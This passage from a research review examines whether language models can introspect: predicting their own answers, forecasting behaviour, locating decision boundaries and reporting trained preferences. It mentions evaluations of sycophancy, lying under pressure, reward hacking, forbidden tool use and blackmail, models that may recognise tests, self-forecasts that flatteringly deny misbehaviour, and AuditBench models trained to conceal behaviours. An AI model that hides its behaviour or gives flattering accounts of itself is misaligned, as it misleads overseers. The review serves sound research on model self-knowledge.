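Song and colleagues' definition of introspection requires that an outsider with equal or less computation do worse. They proposed it in response to a weaker definition suggested by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, under which a model introspects whenever it correctly describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object with an example in which someone takes a sleeper's temperature. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

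Comşa and Shanahan's example also involved temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and a second token 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them in those proportions. At 0.5, the split becomes about 99 to 1, and at 2 it becomes 75 to 25. They asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low.

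Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual temperature, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported high temperatures more often after writing about fictional creatures.

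In a second study, Song and colleagues gave each sentence and a description of its prompt to all four models. Models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than the other models did, and none did better than chance.

The models' answers thus depended on the style of the text, which any reader could judge. But temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities, so it is never an input to the forward pass. A model can infer it only from the text, which contains more tokens that the model assigned low probability when the temperature is high. A model that compared the text with its own probabilities would have an advantage over an outsider, but these models apparently did not do so. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can predict their answers, which do depend on the forward pass.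 *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adapts the criterion to test whether models can control their own internal representations.

If applied strictly, the criterion also excludes much of what Binder and colleagues found. Anyone with access to Llama can learn the second character of its one-word answer by giving it the original prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. That method is almost always right, while Llama's self-predictions are right about half the time. Binder and colleagues note that one could simply run the model. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, which makes sense only if the outsider has to be a different model.

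Long answers are a better test of the criterion. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it reaches a verdict, running it takes about 1,000 forward passes, while a prediction takes only a few. A reliable prediction would give the user information they couldn't get by running the model with the same amount of compute. Introspect-Bench's dilemmas involve long answers of this kind, but Binder and colleagues' models failed on most of their tasks with long answers.

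### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

More recent experiments test whether newer models can predict if a change to a prompt would change their answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 623, and both models solved it. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. But when shown the two versions and asked whether their answer would differ, both models said it would not.

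Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to write a short program that finds the largest number in a list. It used a loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also asked for variables with names such as "for_" and "while_", it used a loop in all five. Asked to predict the effect of this change, the model replied that it would probably still use a built-in function and no loop. It had space to reason in writing and could have drafted a solution to each version, but it argued instead from what a typical solution looks like.

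High accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts no change is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess. By this measure, models have some skill at predicting their own answers but are far from perfect. On questions about whether an edit would change their answer, some smaller models scored higher than stronger ones.

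Training improves models' predictions of their own answers, as it did for Binder and colleagues' models. Zeng and colleagues used it to raise the overall scores of three families of open models, but they concluded from experiments across models that the gains may not come from privileged access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it. Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training models to predict the results of such tests on themselves made their predictions more accurate, including on kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

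Karvonen and colleagues also gave an outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading the internal activations of the model it was predicting. None of them made it more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. A good record of past behaviour may be more useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside analyst predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had the model's record.

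## Language models forecasting their conduct and locating their decision boundaries

Asking a model to predict the second letter of its answer tests whether it can predict one reply to one prompt. People who deploy a model usually want broader predictions, such as how often it would accept a wrong answer that a user insists on, or how much a patient's record would have to change for it to give a different diagnosis. Developers can measure this only in situations they can feasibly stage. For other situations, it would help if the model could forecast its own behaviour.

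A model's *stated* behaviour is what it claims it would do, and its *revealed* behaviour is what it does when tested. *Strangers to Themselves* cites some studies that found persistent gaps between the two, and others that found stated values or preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. It argues that both groups of studies lack a baseline forecast made without consulting the model. If AI assistants mostly behave alike, a model could predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing what assistants are like.

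### Scoring a forecast

The researchers compared forecasts with behaviour on nine evaluations. These cover demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy, lying under pressure, reward hacking (choosing an answer the model thinks is wrong because it earns more points), the use of forbidden tools, blackmail and similar harms, and two aspects of how a model handles airline customers who demand something against the rules. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran these three with and without written reasoning and counted each version separately, for twelve entries in total.

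In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Whenever the model is right, the user insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers record the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

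The score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across subjects. It is +1 if the two rates rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. A model therefore scores well if it forecasts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often, even if all its forecasts are too low. A model that makes the same forecast for every subject scores zero.

Even a perfect forecaster would not reach +1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. Suppose that a model gives in 30% of the time on average, that its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the researchers test 20 answers per subject. The highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect is then

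√[ 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ] ≈ 0.83

This is the *noise ceiling*. The researchers estimated it by simulation for each model and evaluation, and excluded cases where chance accounted for more than half of the variation in the measured rates. Without this step, a low score could mean either that the model is poor at predicting its own behavior or that its behavior is too unstable to predict.

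### The same question about AI agents in general

When the researchers described the sycophancy test to Llama 3.3 70B, it forecast that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. When they showed it the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37, even though it used no forecasts from Llama.

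To test whether a forecast relies on knowledge of a particular model, the researchers also asked each model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model draws on knowledge of itself, its forecast of its own behaviour should be less accurate when the question doesn't mention it. The table shows the correlation between the forecasts and the target model's behaviour, averaged across models and evaluations.

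| Source of the forecast | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
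| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | None from the target model | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, the two questions worked about equally well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance.

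Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so the +0.35 overstates the problem. A fairer test compares each model's forecasts about itself with its own behaviour and with that of every other model. The correlation was +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the others', so a model's forecasts about itself described the other models almost as well as they described it.

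On some evaluations, there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. The researchers estimated the share of a model's stable behaviour that the other models do not account for as

1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 44%. It was only about 4% for exam accuracy, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, but it was much higher for demographic bias and the airline evaluations.

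The airline evaluations are also where asking the model about itself did better than asking about agents in general, by 0.20 on both. This is only weak evidence that models know something about themselves where they differ most, because each score rests on just seven conditions and other models' answers about themselves did about as well. Across all the evaluations, forecasts based on the exact items added a little to what the other models' behaviour predicted (partial correlation +0.12), which could come from self-knowledge or just from reading the items carefully.

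The comparison is clearest on the five evaluations with short exchanges, where the model is given everything that defines the test. On these, the average correlation was 0.31 for questions about the model and 0.37 for questions about agents in general. In the other four evaluations, which are agentic, the model takes a series of actions but the forecaster is given only the opening. Poor forecasts there may reflect how hard it is to predict the course of a long interaction. Sometimes there was also no variation in behaviour to forecast. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in the blackmail evaluation, perhaps because they recognised it as a test.

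The researchers did not require the models to write out an answer to each item before making a forecast. They list this method, open self-simulation, as future work. Their results therefore concern the forecasts models produce when asked, and a model that first tried out its policy on the items might do better.

Instead of asking a model what it would do, researchers can write new scenarios from the description and watch how the model behaves in them. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only +0.14. The correlation was much higher on the blackmail evaluation, at +0.56, but it fell to +0.27 when the researchers gave the scenario writer the original test material. The new scenarios kept the email inbox format but usually left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

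### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself does affect the level of its forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, they forecast higher rates for themselves than for agents in general.

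When asked what it would do, a model often seems to state a policy, such as "I would not", and forecasts exactly 0%, though it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly can strengthen the denial. A small Gemini model forecast an average reward-hacking rate of 75%, but this dropped to 0% once the description made clear that it would be choosing wrong answers for points.

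*Strangers to Themselves* recommends asking about AI agents in general when direct measurement is impossible, and concludes that a statement like "I would not" should not reassure anyone. The second point is well supported, but the first is less so because the average error was about the same either way, at 25 percentage points for questions about the model and 27 for questions about agents in general. In the reward-hacking evaluation, the models' forecasts for themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while those for agents in general were 31 points too high. Asking about agents in general reduces the flattery but may produce an error in the other direction. The researchers added the analysis of flattery after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

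### Stronger models and fine-tuning

The stronger models were not detectably better at forecasting their own behaviour. On four evaluations that could be scored for both groups, their correlations were 0.02 higher than the weaker models' when they had only a description. The uncertainty runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Where stronger models did improve with the exact items, they also became better at predicting other models, which suggests that they had learned more about how AI assistants behave rather than about themselves.

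In a more direct approach, the researchers fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured tendency to answer "yes" to different kinds of question, and tested their forecasts on kinds of question left out of the training. All four became better at predicting themselves. But the fine-tuning also changed how they answered, so a model could learn to describe its old behaviour rather than its new behaviour. Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour changed much less, and its two correlations were almost equal.

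The published forecasts of Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose behaviour changed most, had a correlation of 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour. The paper presents the model as partly describing its former self, but these figures suggest the opposite. Even so, a developer who measures a model's new behaviour and trains the model on it may change the behaviour again, and would have to repeat the process until further training no longer changed anything.

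The benefits were also narrow. When the researchers instead trained Llama to predict properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, its accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts of its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

One possible reason is that a network can compute a property of a single answer in one forward pass, but not a rate across hundreds of situations. The rate depends on what the policy would do in each situation, so the model would have to run through many cases or have memorised the result. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine the networks' internals to test it.

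### Finding the edit that flips an answer

A model can also describe its policy with a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have changed its answer. For example, a model that predicts heart disease might add that it would have predicted no disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. The *decision boundary* separates the inputs that lead to one answer from those that lead to the other, so if a model could locate this boundary, it could give the smallest change to the input that crosses it.

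*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict their own judgements, using tasks small enough that the researchers could ask each model about every possible case. In the income task, the model is given a person's age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate) and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. This gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible people. The other two tasks cover 1,600 houses, which the model judges to be worth more or less than $1.5 million, and 1,936 patients, whom it judges to have heart disease or not. The test doesn't depend on whether the judgements are correct.

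The researchers then asked the model to revise each case so that its own answer would change. A revision is *valid* if the model gives the other answer when it sees the revised case in a new conversation. To measure the size of a revision, they took the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averaged over the features. In the income task, this is

d = ½ × (change in age ÷ 79 + change in education level ÷ 23)

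The *excess distance* of a valid revision is its size minus the size of the smallest valid revision. Finding the smallest valid revision requires a complete map of the model's answers.

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with a high school diploma earns less than $50,000, and that the nearest person for whom it predicts more is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, five levels higher. The model might propose any of these revisions:

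| Revised person | Size of revision | Model's new answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, master's degree | 0.194 | Above $50,000 | Valid, with an excess distance of 0.085 |
| 30, bachelor's degree | 0.109 | Above $50,000 | Valid and as small as possible |
| 30, less than a year of college | 0.043 | Below $50,000 | Not valid |

To determine that the bachelor's degree is the best choice, the model must also correctly predict that it would still answer "below" for every closer person, including a 47-year-old with a high school diploma.

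The study used seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, all now old. When asked only for a revision that would change their answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one. In the income task, 97% of revisions were valid on average, but most were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. Choosing that house takes no self-knowledge, since anyone would expect a model to value it highly.

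When the researchers asked for the smallest revision that would work, and explained how they would measure it, validity in the income task fell to an average of 36%, ranging from 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the other two tasks, no model exceeded about 40%. The valid revisions were now close to the best possible, partly because a small revision is valid only if the case started near the boundary. Across all models and tasks, 14.9% of revisions were the best possible, compared with 2.9% under the first instruction.

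A model is unhelpful if it gives a patient a target that requires a larger change in blood pressure than necessary, and misleading if the change is too small to alter the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues got much the same results when they reworded the request, used other measures of distance or made the models' output more random.

### What limits performance

A model could fail this test without lacking self-knowledge, for example if rephrasing the question moved its boundary. Across 50 wordings of the income question, however, Llama 3.3 70B's answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed revisions failed under every wording. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures.

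The models might also have been unable to work out which revision was smallest. In a separate test, they had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one. Models that do not reason in writing chose correctly 58% to 72% of the time, so difficulty with arithmetic may have limited their performance. The reasoning models scored 99% to 100%, but they were no better at finding valid small revisions.

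The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the house task and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. The model compared distances and reasoned about what makes houses expensive, and it often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model.

The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose a revision, imagine seeing it in a new conversation, predict its own answer, adjust the revision accordingly, repeat this for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest one it expected to work. In one trace, the model had valued a 10,000-square-foot house above $1.5 million. It reasoned that removing 500 square feet might be enough, and predicted that it would value the smaller house below the threshold. The plan raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the researchers noticed that many of the model's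 predictions about itself were wrong.

The researchers tested one model on one task and did not measure how accurate its self-predictions were. They also did not test whether another model could locate the boundary better, so the study shows that the model knew little about its boundaries, but not whether it knew more than an outsider would.

The models had to imagine their answers because they could not query themselves in a new conversation. If they could, the task would be easy. A model whose answer changes only once as the person's age increases could find the turning point among the 80 ages in about seven queries by halving the range each time. Checking every possible person would take 1,920 queries. Querying itself this way is ordinary self-simulation, which requires one full run per case.

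### When explanations help an observer

Despite these failures, a model's account of its reasons can help someone else predict its behavior. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs using its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

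*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a later study that Mayne also worked on, used the counterfactual version. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same data set, differing in at most two features. The observer did this once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

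gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.1% with it. The gain, or the share of errors that the explanations eliminated, is 9.6 ÷ 27.5, about 35%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with both human users and language models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes those results as positive.

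Explanations improved the three weaker observers' predictions by 11 to 12 percentage points and the two stronger observers' by about 5. Without explanations, all five predicted a different answer too often, expecting a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%, so part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' bias. A language model may also be an imperfect substitute for a human reader because it can bypass the explanation, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* indicates. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation controls for what the observer could work out unaided.

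Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all of the observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and the Gemma 3 models' explanations made observers less accurate.

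### How a useful explanation can miss the boundary

These findings are compatible because an observer can benefit from much less information than is needed to locate a model's decision boundary. Suppose a model attributes its prediction of heart disease to the patient's age and chest pain. An observer can guess that the model would answer differently for a much younger patient who has no chest pain, even without knowing the age at which the answer changes. The study also grouped ages and other numbers into broad bands, so changes were usually large enough that a rough sense of direction helped. In the boundary study, knowing the direction was enough to make a revision valid but not to keep it small.

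The observer also has the model's actual answer to a nearly identical case, which a forecaster in *Strangers to Themselves* usually lacks. The explanation only has to extend that answer to a neighbouring case, while a forecast has to cover a whole class of situations.

Most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family, observers still got 88% to 95% of the original gain. Sensible reasons for an answer are informative about most models that give it.

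In all five model families, a model's own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain over replacements from other families. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence of privileged access. But the comparison included no replacements from the same family, so it does not rule out that a nearly identical model's explanations would have worked equally well, as Song, Mahowald and Hu found for judgements about grammar.

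Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Selecting unexpected behaviour made their test harder in one respect, because general knowledge of sensible reasons is less useful for predicting it. They also trained models to explain such behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

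Developers could also train models directly to give explanations that help observers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Under this standard, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a good explanation if true, although it describes a bad policy. It would also locate a decision boundary exactly, which the models in the income task could rarely do.

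## Language models reporting preferences they were trained to act on

Any competent model could produce most of the useful content in another model's explanation of an answer. To test whether a model can report facts about its own policy that it couldn't infer from general knowledge, researchers can train it to act on preferences nobody would guess, then ask it to describe them.

### Random weights for invented characters

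Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher score:

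U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, wᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first condo is three quarters of the way up the range for ceiling height and halfway up for floor area, so the two attributes contribute −60 + 15 = −45. The second is a quarter of the way up both ranges, so they contribute −20 + 7.5 = −12.5, and Macbeth chooses this condo even though it is smaller and has a lower ceiling.

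The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. If a model learns this rule, the five weights completely describe its policy for condos. Anyone who knows them can calculate which of two condos it would choose, even for pairs it has never seen. Models lacked this kind of counterfactual knowledge when researchers asked them for the smallest change that would flip an answer.

Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to infer the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged ten replies. The table shows the correlations between the sets of weights.

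| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from choices, and the characters' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred from choices, and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred from choices, and reports by the original model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred from choices, and reports after training on other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense cannot explain the results in the second row, because a random character is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The third row confirms this, since the original models had the same general knowledge but could hardly guess the weights. The fine-tuned models could not have worked out the weights from their own choices either, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

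For the last row, the researchers trained each model to state the weights of half the characters and tested it on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had only ordinary assumptions. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This result is harder to interpret because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

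### One vector for the choice and the description

The method extends a finding by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to take risks without telling the models that they took risks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that one such model described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Betley and colleagues found similar self-descriptions in models they trained to write insecure code or to steer a person into saying a particular word.

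The mechanism can be very simple. At each layer, a network represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a Gemma model on risky or safe choices had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its activations. In the model that chose safely, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained only a steering vector, without changing the network's own weights, the model still described its attitude to risk correctly.

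In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got similar results for insecure code and the word game. They also found that the risk vector made a model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, compared with 76% to 87% for the vectors made for code. The vectors therefore seem to carry content about a particular behavior rather than a general ability to describe oneself.

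*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the steering result as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But a vector that pushes a model towards the idea of risk would make it choose risky options and say "risk" when asked about its attitude, without the model examining how it chooses. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the report and the behaviour might be two separate effects of the same training. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention leads to an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes.

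A push towards a single idea is a less plausible explanation for five unrelated numbers per character. Even so, Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected or acquired a disposition to report the preferences when they learned them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that a model may simply retrieve a stored fact about its preferences, which in these experiments might even be a fact about Macbeth rather than the model.

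### Accurate choices before accurate reports

A model's reports can therefore match its choices for the wrong reason. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report *faithful* if it agrees with what the model does, and *grounded* if the process it describes causes the report. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

They repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 characters. They trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. For each character, they compared the true weights (p), the weights inferred from the model's choices (p̂) and the weights it reported (p̃):

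- decision performance = correlation between p̂ and p
- faithfulness = correlation between p̂ and p̃

A model that had learned the wrong preferences could still be faithful if it reported those wrong preferences accurately.

All five models reached a decision performance of about 0.9, so even the smallest could learn to choose as the characters would. Before training, every model except the smallest was more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences removed this agreement, and only the 32B model began to recover it. The 4B and 8B models ended with clearly negative faithfulness, which is worse than random reporting. They tended to report liking attributes that they chose against.

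Atkinson and colleagues then tuned the training of the 32B model and compared two saved versions:

| Saved version | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training consisted entirely of choices, yet the reports of preferences went from poor to accurate while the choices improved only modestly. Good choices are therefore weak evidence that a model can report the preferences guiding them.

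The delay may not be typical. The researchers picked this run from 15 training configurations, partly because its reports were faithful. Of the two Gemma 4 models tested, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, became strongly faithful. In its runs, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. The early Qwen3 model also did much better when it could reason in writing before reporting, so it apparently had the information but could not report it immediately.

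### Three tests inside the network

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues first removed the adapter from the 64-layer network a few layers at a time, working from either end. The preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. Layers run in order, so a layer that helps to put preferences into words can only use information that is present by the time it runs. The researchers suggest that the model becomes faithful once it stores its preferences early enough for its existing reporting mechanisms to use them.

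The second test directly changed where the model stored its preference. The 14B model had not become faithful when the researchers trained an adapter on all 40 of its layers, but it became markedly more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 and froze the rest. The adapter's smaller size does not fully explain the improvement, because faithfulness was around zero or negative when they froze early layers and trained only later ones. The result is causal evidence that where a network stores a preference affects whether it can report it. It also suggests that the 4B and 8B models may have scored negatively because they stored their preferences in layers that were too late, though the researchers call this speculative.

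The third test compares the parts of the network that drive choices with the parts that drive reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of very small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the unfaithful checkpoint and the other on top of the faithful one. They kept only pairs in which both adapters produced good choices, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the first adapter and above 0.9 for the second.

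They gradually turned each adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two lists of scores, d and r. The similarity of the lists is

similarity = (d · r) ÷ (|d| × |r|)

where d · r multiplies the matching scores and adds up the results, and |d| and |r| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. If three components score 4, 1 and 0 for choices and 3, 2 and 0 for reports, the similarity is 14 ÷ (√17 × √13), or about 0.94. If they score 0, 1 and 4 for reports, it is 1 ÷ 17, or about 0.06.

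The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the contributions to reports and choices both peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, the contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to choices peaked at layer 49, too late to inform the reports.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

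### Shared causes and correct guesses

A model's reports could match its choices even if it learned to choose and to report separately. The internal tests are used to look for a shared cause, and they can be run even if the report is in a code or language that nobody understands. A model with accurate reports but low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer through an ungrounded process.

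The comparison does not fully separate the two properties. Every faithful adapter used the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the earlier, so other changes between the checkpoints could explain some of the difference in similarity. In a test that avoids this problem, with 100 characters all in the early model, similarity rose with faithfulness, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. A more decisive comparison would include a model that learned its preferences and the matching statements separately, so that its reports were faithful but known to be ungrounded.

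The similarity score is also unreliable for judging a single model. Scores among the faithful models had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as a typical unfaithful model.

A shared cause also does not give the model privileged access in the strict sense. Atkinson and colleagues inferred each character's weights from 16 choices but averaged 24 reports. An outsider who can ask the model to choose can therefore recover its preferences with no more queries than the reports require. Singh and colleagues make the same point about Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, where the model has an advantage only over an observer who cannot sample its choices.

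### Training models to explain their own computations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces attempts to make programs explain their decisions back to MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give such explanations, using the results of experiments on a model as the correct answers.

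In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, was right 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% and almost always claimed that the hint made no difference. Models also had an advantage over other models in predicting the effect of replacing some of their own activations.

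In another task, the trained model had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at most 74.1. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, so a closely related model did as well as the model itself, as with judgements about grammar. Singh and colleagues argue that such advantages follow from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations while a different model has to learn to translate them.

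In these experiments, the model giving the description is a trained copy of the model it describes. A model trained to describe itself can end up describing its old behaviour, as Qwen2.5 72B did in its forecasts. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found the reverse. Its models learned from a fixed set of explanations, but when their behaviour drifted, their own explanations matched the new behaviour better than the fixed ones did. One would expect this of grounded reports, since nothing in the training data described the drift.

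### An existing ability or a new one?

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training mostly brings out an ability that models already have. They built on a method from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* by Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025). They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and then trained a single adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour. They also tested the adapter on AuditBench, a separate benchmark of 56 models, each trained to conceal a behaviour. With the adapter, 50 of them described that behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

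Their main evidence is that training needs to change little in the model. In a smaller model, a minimal adapter on one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. But the adapters produced many false reports, often of behaviours from their training set. With the adapter, even the original Llama reported many of the implanted behaviours, though it had none of them.

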